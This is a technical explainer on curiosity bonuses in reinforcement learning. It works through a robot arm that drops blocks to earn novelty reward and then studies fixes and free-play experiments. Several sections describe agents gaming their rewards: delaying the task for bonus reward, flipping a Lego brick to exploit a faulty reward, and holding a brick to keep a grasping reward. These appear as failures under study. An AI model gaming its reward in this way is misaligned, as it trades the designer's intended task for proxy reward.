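# Curious exploration and its unintended side effects in goal-directed agents

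## How curiosity is built into an agent

Artificial curiosity is a family of machine learning methods that reward a program or robot for encountering something new. Designers use it to train agents (systems that observe their surroundings and act on them) when the reward for the task alone gives the agent too little to learn from. The extra reward, called a curiosity bonus, often helps, but it also changes which behavior the training rewards, so the agent may do things its designer never wanted. A robot arm meant to stack blocks might keep dropping one from new heights and angles, because each drop ends a little differently and so earns more reward. "Curiosity" here refers to a term in a formula, and the method does not require the agent to feel anything.

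### Learning from reward

Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. At each step the agent is in some state (for the robot arm, the positions of its joints and of the blocks) and takes an action, such as a motor command. The action leads to a new state and a reward, which is a number. A policy is the rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. Training changes the policy so that the agent collects more reward.

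More reward over what span? The usual answer, which Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, give among their definitions, is a discounted sum over the whole future:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_{t+1}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that is 100 steps away adds about 0.37 to the sum. The best policy is the one with the highest expected sum, regardless of how the agent achieves it.

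Training of this kind needs some reward to get started. *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Oudeyer, 2018) describes a humanoid robot with a ball beyond its reach. To move the ball, the robot has to push a joystick that drives a toy crane, which can push the ball. Suppose the robot receives a reward only when the ball moves. Standard algorithms alternate between changing the policy at random and adjusting it toward whatever earned more reward. But most random sequences of motor commands miss even the joystick, so repeated attempts earn no reward and the algorithm has no direction in which to adjust. The odds worsen quickly as the chain gets longer. If a task takes ten correct choices in a row from four options each, a random trial succeeds about once in a million.

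A designer could instead reward partial progress, but this requires knowing what progress looks like. Oudeyer gives the example of a baby who has seen a box of sweets on top of a piece of kitchen furniture. Rewarding closeness to the sweets would teach the baby to crawl to the foot of the furniture and stretch out an arm, and would steer it away from fetching a chair to climb on. The baby would do better to forget the sweets for a few months and play. Similarly, *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) treats rewards that the agent generates itself as a way to bridge the gaps between rare task rewards without hand-designed rewards for partial progress.

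### The combined reward

In the simplest design the agent receives both rewards at once, as a weighted sum:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \beta \, r_{\text{curiosity}}$$

The agent receives the task reward $r_{\text{task}}$ for doing what the designer wants, and the positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the bonus. The learning algorithm uses only the total. If $\beta$ is too small, the agent goes back to exploring by random trial, and if it is too large, the bonus can outweigh the task. Some designers leave out the task reward for a phase of training, so that the agent learns from the bonus alone.

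The first level of the video game Montezuma's Revenge has 24 rooms full of traps, and points are so rare that most published agents averaged close to zero, according to Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*. Their own agent, which received a bonus for unfamiliar screens, learned within 50 million frames of play to pass consistently through 15 of those rooms.

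### Four bonuses

Designers differ over what should count as new. The oldest and simplest measure is a **visit count**. If $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$, the bonus is

$$r_{\text{curiosity}} = N(s,a)^{-1/2}$$

so that a robot's tenth push at the same block pays about a third of what the first one paid. Bellemare and colleagues trace this form to work by Strehl and Littman in 2008, who could prove a bound on how much reward such an agent loses while it learns.

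Plain counting doesn't work well in large worlds because the same camera image rarely appears twice, so almost every state looks new. Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a pseudo-count $\hat N$. A statistical model assigns each image a probability $\rho$, then a higher probability $\rho'$ after training on the image once more. The pseudo-count is $\hat N = \rho(1-\rho')/(\rho'-\rho)$. A rise from 0.10 to 0.11 gives a pseudo-count of about 9, while a rise from 0.001 to 0.011 gives about 0.1, so the second image counts as nearly unseen. In their experiments the bonus was $0.05\,(\hat N + 0.01)^{-1/2}$, which is 0.5 for a pseudo-count of zero and about 0.005 for a pseudo-count of 100.

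**Prediction error** needs a world model, a learned predictor of what will follow from the agent's actions. The bonus is the gap between the forecast and the outcome:

$$r_{\text{curiosity}} = \lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

Here $\phi$ is a compressed description of the state and $\hat\phi$ is the world model's forecast of it. The agent gets a large bonus if, for example, a block rolls off the table when the model predicted it would land flat. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, trained $\phi$ on the task of inferring which action was taken between two successive states, so that it would leave out whatever the agent cannot affect. A popular variant called random network distillation replaces forecasting with a copying task. One neural network learns to copy the output of another whose weights are random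 and fixed, and the copying error serves as the bonus because it is large on unfamiliar states.

**Ensemble disagreement** uses several world models at once. Each model learns to predict the next state, and *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) defines the bonus as the variance of their predictions. For $k$ models $f_1, \dots, f_k$ with average prediction $\bar f$, this is

$$r_{\text{curiosity}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert f_i(s,a) - \bar f(s,a) \rVert^2$$

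If five models predict five different resting places for an oddly shaped block, the agent receives a bonus for dropping it. The bonus disappears once the predictions agree, even if they are wrong about individual drops. Where an outcome is random, models with enough data tend to settle on the same average, so the bonus fades even though the prediction error remains.

**Learning progress** pays for the improvement in prediction. If $e_n$ is the world model's error on some event and $e_{n+1}$ its error on the same event after one more observation, then

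$$r_{\text{curiosity}} = e_n - e_{n+1}$$

In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, Schmidhuber (2010) illustrates the idea with a room of red and blue boxes. Each red box holds a new pattern that the agent can easily learn, and each blue box holds pure noise. An agent rewarded for prediction error would keep getting reward from the noise. If the reward is for learning progress instead, only the red boxes provide it, and the agent need only learn to open the next unopened red box.

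The best bonus depends on the environment and on what the designer wants from exploration. *Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of intrinsic reward (rewards an agent generates itself) in artificially generated environments. With few exceptions, a bonus for the size of the update to the world model, which is closely related to learning progress, was best at discovering states and at making the model accurate. A bonus for rarely visited states was best at spreading visits evenly. A mixture of the two came close to the best on all three measures and also did very well at collecting task reward.

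### Early history

Jürgen Schmidhuber built the first of these systems around 1990, using prediction error as the reward. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991) defines curiosity as the desire to improve a world model, and explains that the earlier controller was meant to earn reward wherever the model predicted badly. As the model learned, the reward would fall, and the controller would become "bored" and move on. But some parts of the world are random, so prediction error there stays high and the controller keeps earning reward. (Later researchers made the same point with an agent in front of an unpredictable television.) The 1991 paper instead rewards the expected reduction in prediction error.

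It also contains an early version of the combined reward. At each step the controller receives any external reward plus the change in a second module's estimate of how reliable the world model is. In a test world of 100 states, some with random reactions and some with fixed ones, the curious system reduced the model's error on the predictable reactions up to ten times faster than random search. The world was small and random search is a weak baseline, but the reason for the gain was clear enough: random search wasted much of its time on states where there was nothing to learn.

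Frédéric Kaplan and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer took up progress in prediction in 2003 and made it central to robots that learn somewhat as infants do. Comparing successive prediction errors can be misleading, because an agent that turns from a tumbling block to a blank wall makes smaller errors without having learned anything. *Computational Curiosity (A Book Draft)* (2015) describes a refinement from 2005 that compares errors between similar situations instead. *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms* summarises Oudeyer and Kaplan's classification of the field, in which knowledge-based rewards depend on how well the agent can predict and competence-based rewards depend on what it can do. The robot with the joystick is an example of the competence-based type. It set itself goals such as moving its hand or the crane, spent its time on those where it was improving fastest,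 and learned to move the ball within a few hours, although nobody had marked the ball as important.

### Curiosity as a means and as an end

An agent with a task would not need a bonus for exploring if it explored well. Lidayan and colleagues show why with the example of a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. It can eat there for a sure reward of 21, or give up 5 to look at a neighbouring bush, which has better food one time in ten. If the caterpillar's discount factor is high enough, it should look, because a good bush would feed it for a long time and a bad one would mean only a wasted detour. If the discount factor is low, it should stay and eat. In both cases, the task reward is enough to determine whether it should explore. Seeking information because it helps to reach some other goal is called instrumental curiosity.

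They define the value of information as the difference that knowledge makes to future task reward:

$$V_I = V^*(s, h) - V^*(s, h_0)$$

$V^*(s,h)$ is the reward that an ideal learner can expect from state $s$ after the experience $h$, and $V^*(s,h_0)$ is the reward it could expect from the same state with only its starting beliefs. Searching an empty part of a maze has positive value because the learner can rule that part out. Watching an hour of television has no value if it cannot help the learner earn more reward, however surprising the programmes are.

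Computing this quantity exactly means planning through everything the agent might learn. The common algorithms don't take it into account, and use the bonus as a stand-in. But a bonus rewards novelty whether or not it is useful, so in training novelty becomes an end in itself. This is terminal curiosity, and people disagree about whether advanced AI would need any. The two kinds of curiosity produce much the same behaviour as long as new things are also useful, and problems start when they are not.

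### Side effects and unsafe exploration

Two older ideas from AI safety, side effects and safe exploration, help describe that trouble. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that has to carry a box across a room with a vase in its path. If the reward covers only the box, the robot will probably knock over the vase whenever that is quicker. The broken vase is a side effect, a change to the world that the task did not require and the reward did not count. Safe exploration is the problem of keeping an agent's experiments from doing harm that is irreversible or outweighs what the agent learns. For example, a cleaning robot should try different ways of mopping, but it should not put a wet mop in an electrical socket.

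Amodei and colleagues attribute side effects to a wrong objective, so these would persist even if the agent learned perfectly. Unsafe exploration can happen even under a correct objective, because the agent does not yet know what its actions do. A curiosity bonus affects both problems, because it changes the objective and influences which actions the agent tries. Amodei and colleagues add that an agent that follows a coherent exploration plan over many steps could do more harm than one that moves at random.

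An agent with a curiosity bonus in its reward can go wrong in at least three ways, which need different remedies.

*From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) tested simulated agents in a grid world with walls, slippery ice and deadly lava. In runs of 10,000 steps, the agent rewarded only for information discovered more of the grid than any other, but it often died because it kept exploring the ice and sliding into the lava. An agent rewarded only for control over its surroundings never left its starting place. Adding the two rewards together gave more discoveries per death. A simulated agent can start again after it dies, but a robot can't undo the damage to itself or its surroundings by restarting.

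An agent can spend its effort on the bonus and do less of its job, even if it damages nothing. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) added several bonuses to the same game-playing algorithm. The bonuses helped on Montezuma's Revenge. On a set of five mostly easy games, the pseudo-count bonus lowered the score on every game but one compared with occasional random moves, and two prediction-error bonuses only matched random moves. The researchers had tuned the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge alone, so some of the loss may come from a badly chosen $\beta$. Scores also do not measure how the agents spent their time. Still, a designer who does not know in advance how hard the exploration will be faces the same choice of $\beta$.

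**Effects that persist after training.** The designer can remove the bonus when training ends, but the policy it shaped remains. Lidayan and colleagues point out that the best policy for the task reward plus a bonus is generally not the best policy for the task. A robot arm that learned to drop blocks for the bonus may keep dropping them in use, depending partly on whether the bonus had faded by the end of training. A bonus based on visit counts fades in a small world with a fixed number of states, but it may never fade in a large one.

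There is a mathematical way to limit this last harm. Instead of paying for novelty directly, the designer chooses a potential $\phi$, a score for everything the agent has experienced up to now, and pays only for changes in it:

$$F(h_t) = \gamma\,\phi(h_t) - \phi(h_{t-1})$$

The potential $\phi$ might be the number of different states visited so far. Lidayan and colleagues prove that if $\phi$ can never fall and has an upper limit, no final policy can gain by giving up task reward to pursue the bonus. Under these conditions $\phi$ must eventually level off, and from then on $F$ is the same small constant whatever the agent does, so only the task reward distinguishes one action from another. The proof covers only the policy at the end of training, so it doesn't rule out damage the agent causes during training.

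## The block-stacking case worked through

A robot arm holds a block over a half-built tower. At each step it can place the block, which gives a task reward of 1 and ends the episode (one attempt at the task), or drop it, which gives a curiosity bonus $b$. After a drop, the block is back in the gripper for the next step. The discount factor is 0.95. This example uses invented numbers and leaves out most of what makes real arms hard to control, but it is simple enough to solve exactly.

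The analysis below derives the best policy under this reward, whether or not a learning algorithm would find it. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, analyse several bonuses in the same way, to separate which behaviour a reward favours from how hard that behaviour is to learn.

### When one more drop pays

Placing the block now is worth 1. Dropping it once and then placing it is worth $b$ plus a task reward that arrives one step late, and so counts for 0.95. The drop is worthwhile if

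$$b + 0.95 > 1, \quad \text{that is,} \quad b > 0.05$$

For a task reward $R$ and a discount factor $\gamma$, the threshold is $b > (1-\gamma)R$. It is low because dropping the block only postpones the task reward, and one step of delay reduces the reward's discounted value by 5%.

Suppose first that the bonus is constant, so the arm faces the same comparison at every step. With $b = 0.06$, dropping the block over and over forever is worth $0.06/0.05 = 1.2$, more than the 1 for stacking it, so the arm never stacks. With $b = 0.04$, it stacks at once.

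Now suppose the bonus fades, so that the $n$th drop earns $0.2/\sqrt{n}$. The first drop earns 0.2, the fourth 0.1 and the fifteenth about 0.052. The sixteenth earns exactly 0.05, which makes dropping and placing equally good. So the arm drops the block 15 times, and may drop it once more before stacking it. Looking one step ahead is enough here because the bonus only falls, so once a drop isn't worthwhile, no later drop will be. With 15 drops, the plan is worth about 1.46, of which 1.00 comes from the bonus and 0.46 from the delayed task reward. A designer who checks only whether the block ends up on the tower would record a success, even though the arm has given up more than half of its discounted task reward.

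If there are ten kinds of drop, such as drops from ten different heights, and each kind has its own count, the arm makes 15 drops of each kind, or 150 in all. The value of stacking after those 150 drops, discounted back to the start, is about 0.0005.

If each drop has a 1% chance of chipping the block, the chance of at least one chip after $n$ drops is $1 - 0.99^n$. That is about 14% after 15 drops and 78% after 150. The reward has no term for chips, so the arm would drop a glass block as many times as a rubber one.

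The number of drops depends heavily on two details of the set-up. The first is whether the counts carry over between episodes. If they do, the arm drops the block 15 times in the first episode and stacks at once in all the later ones, so the damage is confined to early training and the finished robot looks well behaved. If the counts reset, the arm drops the block 15 times in every episode. The second detail is that the block returns to the gripper without taking up a step. If fetching it takes one extra step, each drop delays the task by two steps and the threshold rises to $1 - 0.95^2 \approx 0.098$, which leaves four drops. If a drop and its retrieval take five steps together, the threshold is above 0.2 and the arm stacks immediately.

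The problem gets worse as the discount factor rises. At 0.99, the threshold falls to 0.01 and the arm drops the block 399 times. Designers usually choose a discount factor close to 1 so that an agent will work toward distant rewards, but this also means the agent loses little by delaying.

### Size, fading and fine distinctions

With a bonus of $\beta/\sqrt{n}$, the arm keeps dropping blocks while $n$ is below $(\beta/0.05)^2$, so doubling $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.4 roughly quadruples the number of drops, from 15 to 63.

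Real agents are similarly sensitive to the size of the bonus. Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016), in *#Exploration*, gave game-playing agents a bonus of this form and varied $\beta$ on the Atari game Frostbite, with 30 training runs for each setting. In the most finely grained version, the average score was 397 with no bonus, 2,583 with $\beta = 0.01$ and 7,849 with $\beta = 0.2$. With $\beta = 1.6$ it fell to 374, slightly below the score with no bonus.

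If the bonus fell as $0.2/n$ instead, the arm would stop after three drops. But the square root has a statistical justification. The error of an average over $n$ observations shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and *Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) traces the form of the bonus to bounds of this kind. If the bonus fades faster than the error, the agent may stop exploring while its estimates are still poor.

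A bonus for information gained about the world would fade for a better reason. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) prove in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that such bonuses go to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain how its surroundings work. In the block case, an information bonus must eventually fall below 0.05, and the arm then stacks. The result doesn't limit the drops to 15 or any other particular number, since that depends on how much there is to learn about falling blocks.

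The third influence is how finely the agent tells situations apart, and I think it is the easiest to overlook.

If the arm distinguishes ten heights, there are ten kinds of drop. If it records height to a hundredth of a millimetre, almost every drop counts as the first of its kind and receives the full 0.2 bonus. The formula reduces the bonus when a kind of drop repeats, but this happens so rarely that the bonus is constant in practice, and the arm never stacks.

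Tang and colleagues measured this effect too. Their agents sorted game screens by a binary code, and a longer code separated more screens. On Frostbite the average score was 4,683 with 256 bits and 1,117 with 512, although the researchers had lowered $\beta$ to keep the average bonus about the same. The longer code included trivial details of the image, so nearly every screen counted as new.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the code representing each state was written by hand. When it included enemy positions, each new position counted as a new state, so the agent stayed at a distance and watched the enemies move. It scored 1,672, compared with 3,112 when random numbers replaced the positions and 5,661 when the positions were left out.

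The count of 150 drops doesn't measure how much the arm learns from them. Viteri and colleagues describe a machine with an alarm that may or may not ring one day. At the start, the agent can either inspect the machine or play with a display. Inspecting the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display switched off. The display shows random digits and colours according to a rule the agent already knows. Over any horizon of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises their count bonus skips the inspection, because the display offers more variety even though the agent can learn nothing from it.

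### Trying the obvious fixes

The table shows how many times the arm drops the block after each change, with the chance of at least one chip in brackets. Where dropping and placing are equally good, the arm places the block.

| Change | One kind of drop | Ten kinds | Constant bonus of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 (14%) | 150 (78%) | never stacks |
| Task reward of 2 | 3 (3%) | 30 (26%) | never stacks |
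| Task reward of 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bonus halved | 3 (3%) | 30 (26%) | never stacks |
| Bonus ends after 10 steps | 10 (10%) | 10 (10%) | 10 (10%) |
| Penalty of 5 for each chip | 3 (3%) | 30 (26%) | never stacks |

Doubling the task reward has the same effect as halving the bonus, because only their ratio matters. A large enough task reward always works in principle. *Goal Hijacking*, an undated essay on this kind of failure, notes that the discounted value of an endless stream of bonuses is at most the largest possible bonus divided by $1-\gamma$. Here that is $0.2/0.05 = 4$, so any task reward above 4 makes the arm stack at once. But if placing the block takes 20 more steps of careful alignment, the reward has to be above 11. Neither a larger task reward nor a smaller bonus helps an arm that has yet to stack its first block, and a smaller bonus may make that first success less likely.

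Ending the bonus on a schedule caps the number of drops even if the bonus would never fade on its own, but the designer has to guess when to end it. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) compared several schemes on 61 Atari games. Scaling the bonus down steadily during training worked better than a fixed weight, but in some games the agent needed more exploration near the end.

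The paper's method adjusts the weight during training. It trains a second policy on the task reward alone, and puts more weight on the task whenever the curious policy earns less task reward than the second one. In the block case, the curious policy would earn 0.46 against the second policy's 1, so the weight on stacking would rise until the drops stopped. On a randomly chosen game, this method had an estimated 65% chance of beating an agent with no bonus, against 49% for a fixed weight. It cannot help while neither policy has found the task reward, because there is no gap to correct.

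A penalty for damage has to be surprisingly large. A penalty of 5 at a 1% risk costs only 0.05 per drop, which moves the threshold from 0.05 to 0.10. To prevent every drop the penalty has to be 15 times the reward for stacking. If it applies only to the first chip, the arm goes back to its original 15 drops as soon as the block is chipped, because further drops carry no extra cost. It also covers only the damage that the designer thought of, so the arm may still dent the table. (General penalties for impact on the world aim at this gap.)

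The designer could also change when the episode ends. If a drop ended it, the arm would have to choose between $b$ and 1, and the threshold would rise from 0.05 to 1. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) proves a related result for a task in which the agent must reproduce a dictated sequence. In that task, acting correctly also keeps the bonuses coming, so under certain conditions on the reward and the discount factor, no weight on the bonus changes the best policy. In the block case, the bonus conflicts with the task because success stops the bonus. The designer could instead leave the episode alone and rewrite the bonus so that the best policy stays the same, as *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) does.

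### Piaget's infant

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget described an infant who behaved much like the dropping arm in *The Origins of Intelligence in Children*. At ten months, Piaget's son Laurent lay on his back and picked up a celluloid swan, a box and other objects one after another. He stretched out his arm and let each one fall, varying the position of his arm. When something landed in a new place, such as on his pillow, he dropped it there two or three more times before changing the position again.

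Laurent's behavior only partly resembles the arm's. An arm with a count bonus would switch to a new kind of drop every time, because the bonus is 0.2 for a new kind and 0.14 for a repeat. Laurent repeated the same drop before varying it, which looks more like the effect of a reward for learning progress, since a second or third drop shows whether the first result was a fluke. He also had no tower to finish, so dropping things didn't distract him from a task.

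Infants' play is a common model for artificial curiosity. In *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents*, Haber, Mrowca and colleagues tried to reproduce it with a neural network. But children later start to build things. In *Measuring and predicting variation in the interestingness of physical structures*, Holdaway, Bear and colleagues (2021) cite evidence that toddlers readily stack blocks between 17 and 32 months, and ask why people in a room full of blocks build with them instead of throwing them around. They wrote that, at the time, no form of artificial curiosity had led an agent to do elaborate stacking in a physically realistic setting. They suggest that technical limits may explain this, or that the theories may be wrong, because a drive toward whatever is hard to predict may not favour towers, which are easy to predict while they stand.

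The paper's experiments suggest what a better bonus might reward. Adults rated taller towers as more interesting and favoured precarious ones. A bonus that rewarded similar features would draw the arm toward stacking, so whether the bonus conflicts with the task depends on what the designer counts as interesting.

### The flipped Lego brick

A well-known failure from real training runs resembles the dropping arm but has a different cause. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm explored through random noise in its motor commands and received no curiosity bonus. Because it almost never stacked the bricks by chance, the researchers added smaller rewards for intermediate steps, such as 0.125 for reaching the brick and 0.25 for lifting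 it.

In one version the arm flipped the brick over instead of lifting it. Popov and colleagues explain that they had calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick. According to *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), the reward depended on the height of the brick's underside while the arm was not touching it. Turning the brick upside down raises the underside to about where it would be if the brick stood on another one, so the arm was following a faulty task reward when it flipped the brick. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues add that a better reward would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick.

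Popov and colleagues mention another failure, closer to the stylised case, in which the arm held on to the brick instead of stacking it because it would have stopped receiving the grasping reward before it received the stacking reward. The threshold applies to any repeated reward, including one that isn't a curiosity bonus. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, derive a similar threshold for agents that learn by imitating an expert. Suppose the agent receives the same positive reward for each step that matches the expert's, and finishing the task ends the episode. The agent can follow the expert until just before the end, then alternate between a wrong step and a right one forever. This yields at least as much discounted reward as finishing whenever the discount factor is about 0.62 or higher, which includes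 nearly every value used in practice.

In their final experiment, Popov and colleagues rewarded the arm only for a completed stack, and made success easier to find by starting many attempts from a point partway through a successful one. The trained arm stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions.

### Telling the causes apart

When an arm fumbles with a block instead of stacking it, an observer cannot tell from the behaviour alone whether the cause is curiosity or a faulty task reward. Three changes to the training can help.

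**Removing the bonus** makes the arm in the stylised case stack at once, but the Lego arm had no bonus to remove and would go on flipping. The designer has to retrain the policy, because a policy that learned with the bonus may keep its habits. Mark, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Retraining for Online RL*, show how to do this without collecting new data. In a simple maze, they gave an agent demonstrations of a long route to a goal worth 1 and added a count bonus with a weight of 5 so that it would look for a shorter route. The bonus was so large that the best policy did not try to reach the goal. They trained a second policy on the same recorded experience with only the task reward, and it found the short route.

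They repeated the experiment on two simulated walking tasks with rare rewards. On the first task, the agents with the bonus reached the goal in 18% of attempts and the retrained policies in 48%. On the second, the rates were 37% and 98%. Retraining also showed the policy successful steps more often, so removing the bonus may not account for the whole gain. But in a separate check, retraining with the old bonus still in place gave much worse results, which suggests that a fresh start alone was not enough.

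One test is whether the behaviour fades with familiarity. If a fading curiosity bonus is the cause, the arm should stop after 15 drops and start again if it gets a block that it treats as new. A reward for the height of the underside is the same for the hundredth flip as for the first, whatever the block's colour. Fading would point to curiosity, but behaviour that persists may still come from it, because some bonuses don't fade. Mark and colleagues tracked the bonus during training in two environments. It did not fall to zero in either, and in one, a maze for a simulated four-legged robot, it rose.

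**Correcting the task reward** to measure the brick's height from the right point should stop the flipping. In the stylised case, the task reward needs no correction because the agent already receives it only for stacking a block. The designer must change what earns the reward without changing its size, because raising the reward for stacking from 1 to 5 would also end the drops and could make a sound task reward seem to be at fault.

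One test may not be enough to explain the chipped block. Removing the bonus stops the chipping, but so does adding a large enough penalty, so each test alone seems to identify a different cause. The designer could distinguish these causes with four training runs, using the original and the corrected task reward, each with and without the bonus. These runs would also reveal a failure that occurs only when the bonus is combined with the original task reward.

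## Simulated robot arms at play with blocks

In the worked case, the curiosity bonus competed with the arm's task of building a tower. Researchers have also given simulated arms blocks and a bonus but no task, in a training phase known as free play. The bonus is then the only source of reward, so researchers can see which behaviour it favours by itself. They can later set the arm a task such as stacking to test how useful the play was.

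### Planning towards disagreement

Sancaktar, Blaes and Martius (2022), in *Curious Exploration via Structured World Models Yields Zero-Shot Object Manipulation*, let a simulated arm with a gripper play with blocks under a bonus for ensemble disagreement. Their method, CEE-US, starts with several untrained world models and improves them in rounds:

1. A planner draws many random sequences of actions for the next 30 steps.
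2. The world models predict how the arm and the blocks would move under each sequence, and the planner adds up how far the predictions differ along the way.
3. The planner draws new sequences close to those with the highest totals, and repeats this a few times.
4. The arm carries out the first action of the best sequence, and the planner starts again from the new state.
5. After 20 episodes of 100 steps each, the world models train on everything the arm has recorded so far, and the next round begins.

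In symbols, the planner looks for the actions that achieve

$$\max_{a_t, \dots, a_{t+H-1}} \; \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} r_{\text{curiosity}}(s_{t+h}, a_{t+h})$$

where $r_{\text{curiosity}}$ is the variance of the models' predictions and $H$ is the planning horizon, the number of steps the planner looks ahead. Prediction error would not work here, because the agent can compute it only after seeing the outcome. Disagreement is available in advance, for actions the arm has never tried.

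The bonus also shifts the arm's play from one kind of event to the next. When one of the models first learns that a pushed block slides, its predictions differ from those of the others, so the planner keeps sending the arm back to push blocks until all the models predict the sliding. In the experiments, where 45 rounds amount to an hour of arm time, the arm was repeatedly moving single blocks after 8 rounds (roughly ten minutes) and picking them up after about 30 (forty minutes). By round 50 (a little over an hour), it was often throwing and flipping blocks, or moving several at once. Three other curious agents, which learned a policy instead of planning, rarely touched the blocks in 300 rounds.

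Part of this speed comes from how the world models represent the scene. Each model treats every block as a separate object and learns one set of rules for how any block moves and how any two affect each other. Sancaktar and colleagues compared these object-based models with ordinary neural networks in a simpler world, where the task after play was to push four objects to one spot. After 100 rounds of play, the planner delivered 70% of the objects with the object-based models and 8% with the ordinary ones. After 250 rounds, it delivered about 90% with either.

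After play, the designer sets a task by replacing the bonus in the formula with a task reward, leaving the world models unchanged. Without further training, the arm could then stack blocks, throw them at a target, flip them, and pick them up and put them down elsewhere.

In the worked case, the policy could carry its dropping habit into use. CEE-US has no such policy, because its planner works out every action afresh from whichever reward the designer supplies. It keeps only its world models from play, and these are accurate mainly about the kinds of events that occurred then. An arm that mostly threw its blocks would therefore have gaps in its models of stacking, but no particular tendency to throw.

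One practical side effect, even in simulation, was that the arm could push or throw blocks beyond its own reach. This could happen even though the researchers had swapped the usual table for a large plane so that blocks could not fall off. The simulator puts the blocks back at the start of the next episode, but with a real arm somebody would have to fetch them.

### Why a thrown block earns more than a placed one

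The formula has no term for throwing, but Sancaktar, Piater and Martius (2023) report in *Regularity as Intrinsic Reward for Free Play* that bonuses of this kind tend to favour what they call "chaotic" dynamics, in which a small change at the start leads to a very different outcome. Their examples are throwing, flipping and poking, which are favoured over alignment, balance and stability. They attribute this to two practical limits, imperfect world models and a planner that looks only a short way ahead.

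If the models were perfect, their predictions would be identical and no action would earn a bonus. Real models retain small errors, and the physics of the action determines how much those errors affect the predicted outcome. Suppose five models differ slightly in their predictions of how a block leaves the gripper. When the arm sets the block squarely on another one, the differences hardly matter, because all five models predict that it will come to rest in the same place. When the arm flings the block, one model may predict that it lands on a face, and another that it lands on a corner and rolls off in a different direction.

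In a hypothetical example, the five models predict that a tumbling block will move 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 millimetres in the step after it hits the ground, a variance of 2. If their predictions for a block resting on a tower are spread a tenth as widely, the bonus is a hundred times smaller, because variance squares the differences. Practice reduces both bonuses, but a model would have to capture the release extremely precisely to predict the tumble. The bonus for placing blocks therefore fades quickly, while the bonus for throwing them may last as long as the play does.

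The short planning horizon adds to this. At the rate given above, the arm takes 25 steps a second, so a 30-step plan covers 1.2 seconds. A throw brings a reward within that time. A tower might bring one too, because a tall stack about to topple is hard to predict, but the arm would first have to fetch, align and release several blocks, and those steps bring little reward once the arm has practised them. The planner cannot count a collapse beyond its horizon. Sancaktar and colleagues list the horizon among the limits of their method because it caps how complex the behaviour found in free play can become.

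Some direct evidence about the horizon comes from the 2023 experiments, in which Sancaktar and colleagues included a version that uses ensemble disagreement but plans only one step ahead. After the same amount of play, the arm never stacked three blocks using this version's world models, but succeeded in 40% of attempts using those from the version with the longer horizon. Success at throwing fell less with the shorter horizon, from 49% to 30%.

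### Adding a reward for order

A longer horizon and better models are both expensive. The 2023 paper instead adds a second intrinsic reward, for regularity, to pull play towards the arrangements that disagreement neglects. The idea is that a scene is regular if its description repeats itself. For every pair of blocks, the program notes how far apart they are in the two horizontal directions, rounded to a grid and ignoring the sign. If $p(x)$ is the share of pairs with the distance $x$, the reward is

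$$r_{\text{regularity}} = \sum_x p(x) \log p(x)$$

The reward is the negative of Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how varied a collection is. It is zero when all pairs are alike and falls below zero as they become more varied.

Three blocks make three pairs. If the blocks lie at the grid points (0,0), (2,1) and (3,5), the distances are (2,1), (3,5) and (1,4). All three differ, so each has a share of one third and the reward is about −1.10. If the blocks form an evenly spaced row at (0,0), (2,0) and (4,0), the distance (2,0) occurs twice and (4,0) once, and the reward rises to −0.64. If the arm stacks all three blocks, every horizontal distance is (0,0) and the reward is 0, the highest possible value.

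The robot arms build stacks partly because the designers left height out of the description. When they included it, a row on the ground scored as well as a stack, and because rows are easier to find, no stacks appeared. The designers thus introduced the preference for stacks, although they never explicitly rewarded stacking.

The main experiment used six blocks and 300 rounds of free play, each of 2,000 steps, with five independent runs for every version. In the combined version the total reward was

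$$r = r_{\text{regularity}} + 0.1 \, r_{\text{disagreement}}$$

After play, the researchers gave the arm several tasks without training it further. The table shows the average success rates. In the last column, the planner used the simulator itself instead of learned models, which shows how well it could do with perfect predictions.

| Task after play | Disagreement alone | Regularity alone | Both | Perfect predictions |
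|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of three | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Two towers of two | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Pyramid of five | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Pyramid of six | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.81 |
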